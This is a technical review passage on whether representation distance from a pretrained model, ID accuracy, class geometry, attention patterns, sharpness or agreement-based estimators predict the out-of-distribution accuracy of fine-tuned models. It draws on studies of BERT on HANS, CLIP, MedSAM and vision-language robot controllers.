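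However, CCA, CKA and normalised Procrustes would not detect the difference, because they are unaffected by overall scale and, on the training inputs, the feature only changes from x₁ to 1.6x₁ or 1.41x₁. Kumar and colleagues used the plain Euclidean distance between features before and after training, which does detect a change in scale. In a real network, fine-tuning changes some features more than others, so the three measures would probably detect part of the distortion.

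Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers with ten OOD test sets. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On one dataset, of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The difference is small, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001. Even when Kumar and colleagues stopped fine-tuning early, using OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point, it averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

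These results compare the OOD accuracy of different training methods, not of models trained with the same method. The model closest to the pretrained one isn't the most accurate, since linear probing leaves the features unchanged but LP-FT has higher average OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning also beat linear probing by 92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely imitates the training data, and could do better when the pretrained features were poorer. So even for images, a user would have to know that the pretrained features are good and the shift is large before preferring the model whose features changed less.

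### Tasks that require change

How much a model's representations need to change depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compares representations before and after fine-tuning only part of the weights on six language tasks. CKA similarity stayed high on two tasks about whether sentences or questions mean the same thing. On sentiment and grammaticality tasks, it fell in the upper layers as more of the weights were trained. A CKA of 0.8 could therefore mean unnecessary distortion on one task and ordinary learning on another.

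*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports that freezing the pretrained layers led to poor ID performance in models for chemistry and materials science. Fine-tuning moved the representations of OOD inputs much more than those of ID inputs, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues found, though the two studies use different measures. Training on several tasks at once reduced the OOD shift from 6.54 to 1.97. If large shifts can occur mainly on OOD inputs, a distance computed on ID inputs may not reflect them.

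The clearest case against simply preferring the model closest to the pretrained one comes from robotics. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model to control a robot arm. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that rewords the instructions, replaces objects or swaps their positions. They made two additions to training. Anchoring penalises differences between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen pretrained copy, and alignment trains the model to name the direction in which the arm should move.

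| Training | CKA similarity to the pretrained model | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained layers frozen | 1 | 43.1% |
| Anchoring | 0.95 | 68.1% |
| Anchoring and alignment | 0.91 | 71.9% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.34 | 61.0% |

The CKA values aren't strictly comparable, since 0.95 is an average over layers and 0.34 is from the last layer. Still, the best model is at an intermediate distance from the pretrained one, and the closest model is the worst. Cruder ways of limiting change helped little or not at all. A tenfold lower learning rate gave 55.8%, and blending the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones gave 59.0% or 61.8%, depending on the proportions. These models probably stayed closer to the pretrained one too, but they may also have learned less of the task.

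### Evidence from language models

The closest evidence on OOD accuracy comes from Yang and Park's 278 small Transformers. The more a model's weights changed in total during fine-tuning, the lower its OOD accuracy tended to be (correlation −0.40). All the models had the same fine-tuning recipe, so differences in method can't explain the correlation. But the result concerns weights rather than representations, and each model had a different pretraining seed. The models whose weights changed less may have started with better representations and so had less to learn. This explanation couldn't apply to the hundred HANS models, because they all started from the same BERT.

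Yang and Park also fine-tuned two models that generalised poorly while holding each model's layer-5 activations near their own pretrained values. OOD accuracy stayed at or below 0.205, as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Staying close to the pretrained model preserves its representation, so it may not help if that representation is poor.

In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI. They computed CKA between each fine-tuned model and its pretrained version, and separately tested the fine-tuned models on altered text, for example with nouns deleted or characters changed. Their robustness score is performance on the altered text divided by performance on the original text.

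GPT-2 mostly stayed closest to its pretrained version, followed by BERT and then T5. GPT-2 was also the most robust, but T5 came second and BERT third. Ranking the models by closeness therefore orders two of the three pairs correctly by robustness, which is very little evidence of a relationship, and the models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Neerudu and colleagues report no correlation between CKA and robustness.

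The robustness score can also make a weak model look good. On MNLI with nouns deleted, GPT-2 scores 0.85 and BERT 0.83, but BERT starts from a higher accuracy, so both get about 70% of the altered pairs right. WNLI, a small GLUE task about what a pronoun refers to, is a more extreme case. BERT stayed very close to its pretrained version on this task, and deleting nouns or verbs didn't lower its accuracy from 65.1%, which is exactly what a model gets by always choosing the more common answer. BERT had probably learned nothing that the deletions could disrupt. If a set of models includes some that barely learned the task, closeness may predict this kind of robustness simply because those models changed little in fine-tuning and had little accuracy to lose.

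There may be a trade-off in a larger and newer model. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, further trained copies of Llama-3-8B on scientific abstracts, news, YouTube comments or all three. For some copies, they added training sentences in which related words replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives or all three. They then used CKA to compare the original Llama with the copies whose replacements were broader terms, such as "vehicle" for "bus", and with matching copies trained without replacements.

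Copies that had moved further from the original had lower loss in this additional training (a correlation of −0.38 between divergence and loss), but they had higher perplexity on held-out text (0.35), meaning they predicted it less well. One would expect this pattern if the models had become too specialised to the training text. A remark in the appendix leaves the sign of the first correlation unclear, but the main text says twice that loss was lower in copies that had moved further.

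Both correlations pool copies trained on different kinds of text, and differences between those texts could explain much of the correlations. The copies trained on scientific abstracts moved furthest from the pretrained model, with an average CKA of 0.75 compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. Abstracts may also be easier to fit and less useful for predicting YouTube comments. The held-out text includes the kinds of text that the copies trained on, so the outcome isn't OOD accuracy.

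Iyer and Shani also fine-tuned the copies on seven classification tasks and measured ordinary test accuracy. The table gives each group's average CKA and its average change in accuracy compared with copies trained on the same text without replacements.

| Words replaced by broader terms | CKA similarity to the original Llama | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0.810 | +1.6 |
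| Nouns | 0.796 | −0.8 |
| Adjectives | 0.790 | −0.8 |
| All three | 0.743 | −0.5 |

The group closest to the pretrained model did best, but the group furthest from it came second, so distance doesn't reliably predict the ranking of even these four averages.

### Strong correlations in image models

Studies of image models report much higher correlations, but they address a different question. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) examines CLIP, which can classify images without task-specific training by matching them with text descriptions. Fine-tuning CLIP on one task usually lowers its accuracy on others. Xia measured how much of CLIP's original accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, remained after fine-tuning on satellite images or photographs of pets.

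Xia needs only a few hundred unlabelled images from the fine-tuning task to compute the distances, much as the HANS protocol uses MNLI inputs. Across 48 runs, CKA with the pretrained CLIP had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the share of accuracy that remained. The correlation was just as high when Xia computed CKA after the first of six passes through the training data, and it was 0.95 on two other fine-tuning datasets.

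The 48 runs combine two datasets, four learning rates and two methods: full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The learning rate alone has a large effect. Models fully fine-tuned on satellite images kept 55.0% of their original accuracy at a learning rate of 0.000003, but 3.7% at 0.0001. Within a single dataset and method, the average correlation with CKA was 0.79, but those runs still differ in learning rate. Each combination of settings had only three seeds, too few to show whether CKA can rank models that differ only in seed.

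Choosing the run with the highest CKA also helps less than the high correlation might suggest when the runs have similar validation accuracy. Among the satellite-image runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the run with the highest CKA kept 50.1% of the original accuracy, while a random choice would keep 41.2% on average.

In *When Adaptation Hurts*, Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, on photographs of skin lesions. They then tested how well it outlined structures in another set of skin lesion images (close OOD) and in breast ultrasound and mammography images (far OOD). The table gives the rank correlation between CKA similarity to the original MedSAM and the gain in Dice score over the original. Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps with the correct one.

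| Part of the network | ID | Close OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, which processes the image | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Decoder, which produces the outline | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Output layer | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The result depends heavily on which part of the network one compares. From the encoder alone, one would conclude that closeness to the pretrained model hardly matters for accuracy on far-OOD images and slightly harms it otherwise.

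The far-OOD correlation may mostly reflect the training method. Haralovic and colleagues pooled six methods. Three lowered the average far-OOD Dice score by 0.02 to 0.05, and the other three lowered it by 0.15 to 0.18. A distance that only separated two groups of equal size could reach a rank correlation of about 0.75. They also computed CKA on the test images, so their method can't make predictions without unlabelled OOD images.

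In both image studies, the pretrained model can already do the test task. An unchanged CLIP keeps 100% of its accuracy by definition, and an unchanged MedSAM has a gain of exactly 0. On the far-OOD images, all six methods made MedSAM worse on average, so staying close to the pretrained model mostly meant losing less performance. Pretrained BERT, by contrast, hasn't yet learned to judge entailment, so it has no accuracy on HANS to preserve.

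### How much a layer changes and how much it matters

A model's distance from its pretrained version includes all changes, even those that don't affect its answers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared internal changes with their effect on answers in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, each fine-tuned on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and question answering.

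Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching to find which connections inside a model matter. This method estimates how much the output would change if a connection carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review without its sentiment words. They checked the 400 highest-scoring connections by replacing their signals. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

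The layers with the most important connections were generally not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. CKA similarity to the pretrained model was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers, at about 0.7 to 0.9. Part of the mismatch is expected because each layer receives the output of the layers before it, so a late layer's activations can change a lot even if fine-tuning hardly alters that layer's own weights.

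Li and colleagues compared layers within a model, and they measured importance on ordinary inputs rather than OOD accuracy. Their result is still a reason not to assume that the layer furthest from the pretrained model ranks models best. On HANS, too, the models differ most in the late layers, but distances from the best model rank them most accurately when measured in the middle layers.

### Testing the idea on the hundred BERT models

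A direct test would need little computation, because the activations and HANS scores of the hundred BERT models already exist. One would only have to run the pretrained BERT on the same MNLI inputs, measure each model's distance from it, and correlate the distances with the scores. All the models share a pretrained starting point and a training recipe, so differences in these could not explain any correlation.

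It is hard to predict even whether distance from the pretrained model will correlate positively or negatively with HANS accuracy. If fine-tuning mainly damages useful features, the models that moved least should do best. But the average model gets only 28% of the lexical-overlap pairs right, so the better models may have learned something beyond the shortcut, which could require more change. If users need HANS labels to find out which is true, they lose the main advantage of using the pretrained model as a reference.

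The correlation could also be close to zero, because distance from the pretrained model doesn't depend on the direction in which a model moved. One fine-tuned BERT could rely on word overlap and another on sentence structure, and both could be equally far from the pretrained model. Their distances from a model known to do well on HANS could still differ, which may be why the original protocol works as well as it does.

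## Do other measurements on in-distribution data predict OOD accuracy better?

Representation distances predict OOD accuracy only moderately even on the hundred BERT models, so other measurements on ID data may do better. Most of the alternatives describe a single model, so they don't need a reference model chosen using OOD labels. Of the predictors below, only sharpness has a published test on the same BERT models and HANS. The studies of the other predictors don't include CKA or Procrustes, so any comparison with the distances is indirect.

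### ID accuracy

For image models, ID accuracy is often an excellent predictor. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models with different architectures, training settings and amounts of data. They plotted each model's ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On most pairs of datasets, the models lie close to a straight line:

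probit(OOD accuracy) = a · probit(ID accuracy) + b

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of everyday objects, the line explains 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer dataset collected to resemble it. ID accuracy does not always predict OOD accuracy this well. In detecting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

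The line is useful when models differ widely in ID accuracy, but not when they differ only in seed. The hundred BERT models, for example, have nearly the same MNLI accuracy. Among D'Amour and colleagues' BERT-large models, MNLI accuracy was also almost unrelated to HANS accuracy.

ID accuracy is much better at ranking language models of different sizes. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 340 million weights. With one of their two training programs, MNLI accuracy rose with model size from 64% to 86%, and in 14 of the 15 pairs of sizes, the model with higher MNLI accuracy also had higher HANS accuracy. But the five smaller models all scored between 50% and 54% on HANS, where chance is 50%, so most of the pairs differed very little in HANS accuracy.

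ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy less reliably when the models come from different families. When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models on 128 SNLI examples, the largest OPT model reached an ID accuracy of 96.1%, compared with 90.6% for the smallest OLMo2 model. But on PAWS, the OPT model did no better than chance, while the OLMo2 model scored 64.6%.

How well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy also depends on the task. *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark of language models on many OOD datasets, found a linear relationship between ID and OOD scores overall, but an extremely weak one on QQP and MRPC, which test whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant input features can be enough to make models with higher ID accuracy do worse on OOD data.

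### How tightly a model packs its classes

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) predicts OOD performance from the shape of the clusters that classes form in a network's last hidden layer. All its evidence comes from images.

Their measures start from how easily a linear classifier can separate the clusters. Suppose we project the activations onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension *N* is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clusters remain separable at least half of the time. For *P* clusters,

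N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

The effective dimension *D* is roughly the number of directions in which a class's points vary, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. The effective radius *R* is the spread of a class's points relative to the length of their centre vector. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how efficiently the network's compression of each class helps separate the classes.

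For example, if two clusters have an effective dimension of 10 and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives N = 20 / (101Ψ), or about 0.2/Ψ. Since N can't be less than 1, the utility Ψ is at most about 0.2. Shrinking the clusters further would lower the utility without making the classes easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues suggest that a network with low effective dimension and low utility has specialised too much, discarding variation within its training classes that would be useful on other data.

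To test this, they trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with two optimisers, 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and three seeds. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 correlated with higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 across architectures, while ID accuracy correlated with it only weakly and inconsistently.

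This OOD accuracy measures how useful the features are for a new task with new labels, whereas accuracy on HANS measures how often the model's own classifier is right.

Chou and colleagues then applied the method to 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch provides two sets of pretrained weights, v1 and v2. Both sets were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the v2 weights have higher accuracy on it. The method predicts that one set of weights will do better on new tasks if its effective dimension and utility are both clearly higher, and otherwise makes no prediction.

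One of the architectures, RegNet_Y (1_6GF), shows how large the differences can be:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet accuracy (ID) | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Flower species | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |

The published results list verdicts for 14 architectures, each tested on nine new datasets. The predictions were right in 92 of these 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with higher ID accuracy was right in only about 32% of the same comparisons, and in 37% of a larger set that appears to cover all 20 architectures.

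However, the method chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing v1 would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The method was right in seven more, all from the one architecture for which it chose v2. The result is good evidence against relying on ID accuracy here, but much weaker evidence that the two measures can distinguish good weights from bad ones.

The three Vision Transformer architectures are the most relevant to fine-tuning. For these, v1 is a frozen pretrained network with a classifier trained on top, and v2 is the same network fine-tuned on ImageNet. The method chose the frozen network in all 27 comparisons and was right in 12.

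The choice of measures doesn't seem to matter much. Chou and colleagues also tried simpler ones, such as the participation ratio of each class and the average distance between members of a class. The measures, used alone or in pairs, were right in 62% to 76% of comparisons.

ID accuracy was the best predictor on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though not for every kind of corruption. In these tests, the labels stay the same and the network uses its original classifier. Chou and colleagues conclude that the link between compressed classes and poor OOD accuracy doesn't extend to such cases. The task and the classifier also stay the same on HANS, so there is little reason to expect effective dimension and utility to rank the BERT models well.

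Nobody appears to have tested these two measures on fine-tuned language models. The closest evidence is that Yang and Park's geometric summaries hardly predicted OOD accuracy. But those summaries described the models before fine-tuning, so they don't rule out a stronger link afterwards. The two measures would be easy to test on the hundred BERT models, since each model's MNLI activations already form three labelled clusters.

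### Attention patterns that indicate a rule

A more targeted approach is to look inside the model for signs of a particular rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with small Transformers on two synthetic language tasks.

In the first task, 270 models learned to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equally many opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The OOD strings, such as "())(", have equal counts but aren't properly nested. All the models had an ID accuracy of at least 99%, but some accepted every OOD string and others rejected every one.

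Li and colleagues examined the attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much each position in the input contributes to the processing of another. They looked for heads that distinguish positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far, which violates the nesting rule, from all other positions. If a head did this on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings, they called the head hierarchical and predicted that the model would follow the nesting rule on OOD strings.

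Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule. The heads were present in 68% of the models that followed it. (No one-layer model learned the rule or had such a head.)

Part of this success could come from the training settings, because depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues therefore compared several predictors on models held out from fitting. The table gives each predictor's AUC for identifying the models that follow the nesting rule, where 0.5 is chance level.

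| Predictor | Randomly held-out models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the best predictor when some of the other models were trained with the same settings, but they are nearly useless for new settings. They also can't distinguish models that differ only in seed.

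The second task is more relevant to differences between seeds, because its 79 models shared an architecture and training recipe. The models learned to turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

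Here, Li and colleagues looked for a head that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on ID sentences. The AUC was 0.76. Their reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The head therefore helps predict which models follow the rule, but less reliably than in the bracket task.

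They then tested whether the hierarchical heads cause the behaviour they predict, by making every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier positions. One kind of hierarchical head always attends more to violations. Models with such heads followed the nesting rule less after the change, as one would expect. Another kind switches between attending to violations and attending to other positions, depending on how the string ends. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change, so the heads apparently worked against the rule even though their presence predicted it.

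This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their attention on OOD strings. When they classified heads by their attention on ID strings, which the prediction uses, removing either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the question task, removing the relevant heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, although the presence of those heads predicted OOD accuracy.

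A measurement can therefore predict OOD behaviour without identifying its cause. The same applies to representation distances, so PWCCA's good ranking at layer 7 doesn't show that layer 7 causes BERT's errors on HANS.

The main difficulty in using this method elsewhere is knowing what to look for. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance. Their five general statistics don't depend on the nesting rule, but they trained the predictor that combines them on 150 other models whose OOD behaviour was known. CKA and Procrustes don't require guessing the rule, and it would be useful to know how well they rank the same 79 question models.

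### Sharpness

Sharpness is how much a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly. A common intuition is that flat solutions generalise better because their loss rises little under such changes. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 50 of the hundred BERT models.

They mainly used worst-case adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights. If *w* is the vector of weights and *L* the loss on training examples, it is the largest value of

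L(w + δ) − L(w), where |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight *i*

The number ρ sets the size of the allowed changes. One can often multiply some weights by a constant and divide others by it without changing the network's output. This rescaling changes ordinary sharpness but not adaptive sharpness, because adaptive sharpness scales the limit on each weight's change by that weight's size.

Sharpness was almost useless for ranking the BERT models by error. Its Kendall's tau with error on MNLI and on three parts of HANS was never above 0.04 and was sometimes slightly negative. On the lexical-overlap examples, sharpness ordered at most 52% of model pairs correctly, compared with 71% for PWCCA. With 50 models, chance alone can easily produce a tau of 0.1, so sharpness may still be weakly related to error, but a relationship as strong as PWCCA's is very unlikely.

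PWCCA has a slight advantage here because its reference is the best model on HANS, but the difference is large. The loss between models is also more informative than the loss around each one, because Juneja and colleagues found clusters related to HANS accuracy by measuring the loss along paths between models.

For image models, flatness can even go with lower OOD accuracy. Among 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet with various settings, the flatter ones tended to make more errors on sketches and other unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest the learning rate as a likely reason. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions but also changed CLIP's pretrained features more, and the pretrained features were more robust than the ones learned from ImageNet. Sharpness here may partly be an indirect measure of how much fine-tuning changed the model.

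### What unlabelled OOD inputs add

Methods for accuracy estimation have an advantage over the distances, because they also use unlabelled inputs from the new source.

One method uses agreement between models. When a line relates models' ID accuracy to their OOD accuracy, the same line often relates the ID and OOD rates at which pairs of models give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

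*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests agreement-on-the-line on fine-tuned language and image models. Among models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, the method worked reliably only if their classifiers started from different random weights. For language models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the average relative error of the estimates was 11.7% when the models differed in starting weights and 15.4% when they differed in data order. Models that differed only in data order agreed too often on OOD inputs, so the method overestimated their accuracy.

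The hundred BERT models have different starting classifiers, so they meet this condition, but the study doesn't include HANS. In its simplest form, the method also puts every model on a single line, so it ranks them in the same order as ID accuracy does and doesn't help when their ID accuracies are practically the same.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) compared ten methods for predicting OOD accuracy from unlabelled OOD inputs, on 29 datasets and 1,444 models. Only two of the datasets are text: Amazon, where models predict ratings from reviews by new writers, and CivilComments, where they detect toxic comments. The table gives the rank correlation with OOD accuracy for agreement and for average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC chooses a confidence threshold on ID data and estimates accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above it.

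| Dataset | Type | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Text | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| CivilComments | Text | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | Images | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | Images | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| CelebA (blond men) | Images | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays of ill women) | Images | −0.53 | 0.05 |

The correlations on the two text datasets are much higher than PWCCA's 0.57 on HANS. But the benchmark mixes architectures, which probably makes the models easier to rank than models that differ only in seed. None of the ten methods is CKA or Procrustes.

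The last three datasets are more like HANS, because a shortcut that works in training fails on the test group. In CelebA's training data, for example, most blond people are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Confidence is then a poor predictor of accuracy. When Yu and colleagues tested groups without misleading associations like this, the methods worked well again.

Agreement has the same weakness, as the passive sentences in HANS show. Each of the hundred BERT models gets at least 96% of the non-entailed passive pairs wrong. Because there are only two labels, any two of the models must agree on at least 92% of these pairs. Someone without labels could easily conclude from this agreement that the models are almost always right.

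A few labelled OOD examples may be enough to estimate a model's OOD accuracy. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) describes earlier work by Singhal and colleagues on shifts such as MNLI to HANS and QQP to PAWS. They found that accuracy on a small set of labelled OOD examples was a strong baseline for estimating accuracy on the full test set.
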